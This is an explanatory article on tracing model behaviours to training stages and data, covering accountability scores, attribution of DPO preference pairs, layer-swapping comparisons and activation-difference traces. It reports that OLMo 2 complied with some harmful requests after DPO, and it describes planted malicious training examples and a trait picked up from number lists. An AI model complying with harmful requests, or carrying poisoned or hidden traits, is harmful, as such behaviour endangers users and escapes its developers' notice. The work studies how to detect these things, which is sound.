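All four runs would use SFT answers that OpenAI had already collected, so they can't show how the goblins got into those answers. To find out, OpenAI could have GPT-5.4's checkpoints from before and after RL answer the same SFT prompts, then count the mentions of creatures in each set of answers. A large increase after RL would show that the goblins came from that stage, and retraining it without the Nerdy reward would show whether the reward was responsible. If the earlier checkpoint mentioned goblins just as often, OpenAI would have to repeat the comparison on the previous model.

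## Estimating a stage's effect without training again

Only OpenAI could do the four training runs that would explain GPT-5.5's goblins, and even a developer can rarely afford to retrain a large model for every suspected cause. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper evidence in the records of the original run, the training examples and the model's internal state. Someone has to compare this evidence with the results of real retraining at least once to find out how far to trust it.

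### A score from the training record

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues estimate how a finished model would have behaved without one stage's updates. They treat the stage as a set of update steps and calculate its accountability score as follows.

1. During training, save the gradients and the optimiser's state at every step.
2. For each step t in the stage, take the change it made to the weights, θ_{t+1} − θ_t.
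3. Carry this change forward through the rest of training. At each later step k, a small difference between two runs is multiplied by approximately I − η_k H_k, where η_k is the learning rate and H_k is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss.
4. Multiply the result by the gradient of the behaviour measure γ, which records how much the measure responds to each weight. Then add up the results for all the steps in the stage.

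For plain gradient descent with K steps in total, the formula is

τ̂ = Σ_t ∇γ(θ_K) · (I − η_{K−1} H_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t).

The full version also tracks momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it 20% of the way to its best value. Any difference between two runs then shrinks by 20% per step. If one step changed the weight by 0.5, that change would shrink to 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.054, after ten more steps. If the behaviour measure rises by 3 for each unit of weight, the step's estimated effect on the measure is about 0.16.

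The estimate assumes that the runs with and without the stage stay close together. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error that grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The exponential growth comes from parts of training where small differences between the runs grow. A difference that grows by 20% per step is about six times as large after ten. The method should therefore work best for short, late stages and worst for pretraining.

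Adding up the effects of single steps can also underestimate the effect of the whole stage. Suppose the weight in the example starts a stage at a distance of 1 from its best value. Ten steps bring it to a distance of 0.107, so the whole stage moves it by 0.89. If one step is removed, the other nine bring it to 0.134, a difference of 0.027. Ten such effects add up to 0.27, less than a third of the true total. The published proof of the error limit uses a different calculation, in which the stage's own updates simply accumulate, so the limit doesn't cover this error.

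Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with the results of actually retraining models without each stage.

| Data | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.95 on average |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for three stages |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74 |

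These correlations are calculated across test examples, so they measure how well the score predicts which examples a given stage helped most, but not whether it gets the size of the effect right. A score that was always a third of the true effect would still have a correlation of 1 with that effect. High correlations therefore don't show that the method divides credit correctly between stages.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to recognise blonde hair in the CelebA photo dataset, where hair colour is linked to gender. They divided the training into ten parts and scored each by how much it taught the model to rely on gender. As the scores predicted, the model relied less on gender when retrained without the two highest-scoring parts, and more when retrained without the lowest-scoring part.

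The scores of separate stages also add up by construction, so they can't show an interaction between them. For example, RL raised Olmo 3 7B's BigBenchHard score only when DPO had come first. Even a perfect accountability score for the run with both stages would show only the gain, not that it depended on DPO.

The method can also take longer than retraining. In timing tests, calculating the scores took 0.7 to 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, and saving the records had already slowed the original run. Leaving out a single stage and retraining would usually have been quicker. The method saves time when comparing many stages, because one calculation covers all of them.

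The largest language model in those timing tests had 410 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues trained only small adapters on it. They say that using the method on the largest models is still an open question. Their formula is for gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. RL would also be difficult to handle, because a model that had skipped an earlier stage would generate different rollouts, and the saved record contains only the original ones.

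### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

The accountability score applies to whole updates, so it has trouble separating examples used in the same update. When Zhang and colleagues planted malicious examples in a few batches of training data, they could identify those batches from the scores, but the scores were much less informative when they spread the examples evenly over all batches.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for the individual training examples responsible for an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model almost never complied with 120 harmful requests that also contained a harmless formatting instruction. After DPO, it complied 7.6% of the time, though it still generally refused harmful requests without the extra instruction.

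They found this behaviour without looking for it. For a random sample of user prompts, they measured how the model's internal activations differed between its answers from before and after DPO. They then grouped these differences with preference pairs that pushed the activations in a similar direction. Some groups involved harmless habits, such as using more bold text or giving longer replies to greetings, and one involved complying with harmful requests. The method forms the groups automatically, but a person has to read the examples to see what they have in common.

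To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri had the SFT checkpoint read both answers in each pair and calculated

v_pair = ā(preferred) − ā(rejected),

where ā is the average activation over an answer's tokens. They calculated the same difference between harmful answers and refusals for 150 test prompts and averaged the results to get v_behaviour. Each pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

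v_pair · v_behaviour / (|v_pair| |v_behaviour|).

A pair with a high score should push the model towards the behaviour, and one with a negative score should push it away. Scoring all 378,341 pairs takes about 12 hours on one GPU.

They then tested these predictions by repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint, either without the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs or with the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs switched. They did the same with random pairs, with pairs chosen by a gradient-based method, and with pairs in which a language model rated the preferred answer much more toxic than the rejected one. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.6% with the original data.

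| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| By gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| By toxicity ratings | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| By activations | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The selected pairs contributed to the behaviour. Many of the highest-scoring ones contained a harmful request, a preferred answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. Nobody had added these pairs on purpose. OLMo 2's developers collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and GPT-4o sometimes gave the compliant answer a higher grade.

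Removing pairs at random gives a rough idea of the noise. The rate was 6.8% after removing 3,000 random pairs, 8.2% after removing 12,000 and 6.7% after removing 30,000, so repeated runs may differ by about a percentage point. The published error bars don't include this variation because they cover only the choice of prompts. The fall to 2.9% is far larger than that, but the difference between 2.9% and 3.6% could be noise.

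In the random control, switching pairs also lowered the rate, to 5.0%, so nearly half of the fall from 7.6% to 1.7% didn't depend on choosing the right pairs. The wrong labels may have weakened DPO as a whole and left the model closer to its SFT checkpoint. That would explain why the model's score on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to between 68% and 69%, closer to the SFT checkpoint's 53.8%, whichever 30,000 pairs they switched.

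Removing the selected pairs worked better here than removing answers did for Gemini's doubt about the date, which persisted because of the answers that remained. But some of the behaviour remained here too, so the selected pairs were not its only source.

The evidence against particular source models is weaker. Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair containing an answer from any of the four models their method implicated most, two from the InternLM family and two from Google's Gemma family, and the rate fell to 2.3%. But toxicity ratings implicated four other models, and removing their answers lowered the rate to 3.0%. Removing the answers of four randomly chosen models would show how much of each drop depends on which models are removed.

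Finding a topic in the training data is even weaker evidence. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found political content in about 2% to 4% of samples from an OLMo model's SFT and DPO data, but its method found no corresponding direction in the model's weights. The method may have missed one, but common examples may also have little effect. Finding many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data therefore doesn't prove that they caused the model's habit.

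### Comparing the model's internal state

Outsiders often have a model's weights but not its training data. They can still compare what happens inside the model before and after training. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) did this by combining parts of a base model with parts of its instruction-tuned version.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Zhou divided the stack at about 60% of its depth and ran all four combinations of early and late layers from the two models. Each test used the first position in an answer where the two models would choose different tokens. Let Y(early, late) be how much higher a combination scores the tuned model's token than the base model's. With B for base and T for tuned, the interaction is

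[Y(T, T) − Y(T, B)] − [Y(B, T) − Y(B, B)].

This is the same arithmetic as for an interaction between training stages, but here the two factors are parts of the network.

Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, switching from the base model's late layers to the tuned ones raised Y by an average of 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. These increases multiply the odds of the tuned model's token relative to the base model's by about 2 and 11, respectively. The effect of the changes in the late layers therefore depended heavily on changes earlier in the network.

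That isn't true of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after its own. A researcher who tested only the finished models would see a large effect of the late layers in both cases and miss this difference.

Finding where a change takes effect doesn't identify the training data that caused it. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an interaction of 1.57, and DeepSeek's student from the same base had one of 1.39, although the two were trained very differently. Tülu 3's interaction was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after RL. Zhou warns against using these figures to divide credit between the stages, even though most of the increase after SFT came with DPO. Each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different points, so the three figures don't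 come from exactly the same tokens.

A controlled experiment shows more directly that models can learn the same answers in different ways internally. Zhou fine-tuned copies of two base models to give answers in four formats. Some copies learned to respond to ordinary requests for a format and others to invented codes, with the same problems and correct answers. Both groups used the right format at least 99.8% of the time. But the interaction was 5.6 higher with codes for Qwen3 4B and 4.2 higher for Llama 3.1 8B, and it was higher with codes in all six pairs of runs. The size of the difference varied widely with the seed, from 3.1 to 9.5 for Qwen.

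Copying activations between models can also seem to locate a change more precisely than it does. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model on harmful medical advice and found that its activations differed most from the original model's in the third-to-last layer. When they replaced that layer's output with the original's, the answers became more like the original's. But that output depends on all of the original's first 22 layers, so we would expect this result even if the important change were in a much earlier layer. Ciaperoni and colleagues treat the location as a hypothesis and see data attribution as the way to link a change to particular examples or updates.

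Changes in a model's activations after fine-tuning can sometimes reveal the subject of the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts about baking. They averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then translated it into words and used it to steer the model's writing. With the results and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but not the results.

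However, ordinary chat training left few or no such traces, and mixing web text into narrow training data mostly removed them. The traces can also point to a trait instead of the data that produced it. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its activations revealed the preference, but a search of the training data for cats would have found nothing.

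### What developers would need to publish

The three approaches need different kinds of access.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Accountability score | Gradients and optimiser states from the start of the stage to the end of training |
| Attribution to preference pairs | The pairs and the checkpoint from before DPO, plus the training code to confirm the result |
| Combining layers | The weights of both models, with the same architecture |

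The accountability score is the least practical for outsiders, because it needs gradients and optimiser states that the developer must decide to save before training starts. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, so 1,000 steps would take up 14 TB, and the optimiser states would add more. Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the training path from a few major checkpoints, but this would add another approximation.

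Zhou's method works with many released models, including those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. It doesn't work with a model available only through an API, because it requires direct access to the model's layers.

Attribution to preference pairs falls in between. Xiao and Aranguri say they chose OLMo because it is the only recent, competitive open model family with public post-training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. That slightly overstates the scarcity, since Tülu 3's preference data and stage checkpoints are also public. But the Allen Institute for AI released both, so this kind of evidence currently depends heavily on one developer.

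If developers released the checkpoint from before a late stage, along with that stage's data and code, others could test the stage's immediate effect by retraining. They could remove suspected examples, compare the result with removing random examples, and repeat both with several seeds. To find out whether the effect lasted through any later stages, they would also need the data and code for those stages.
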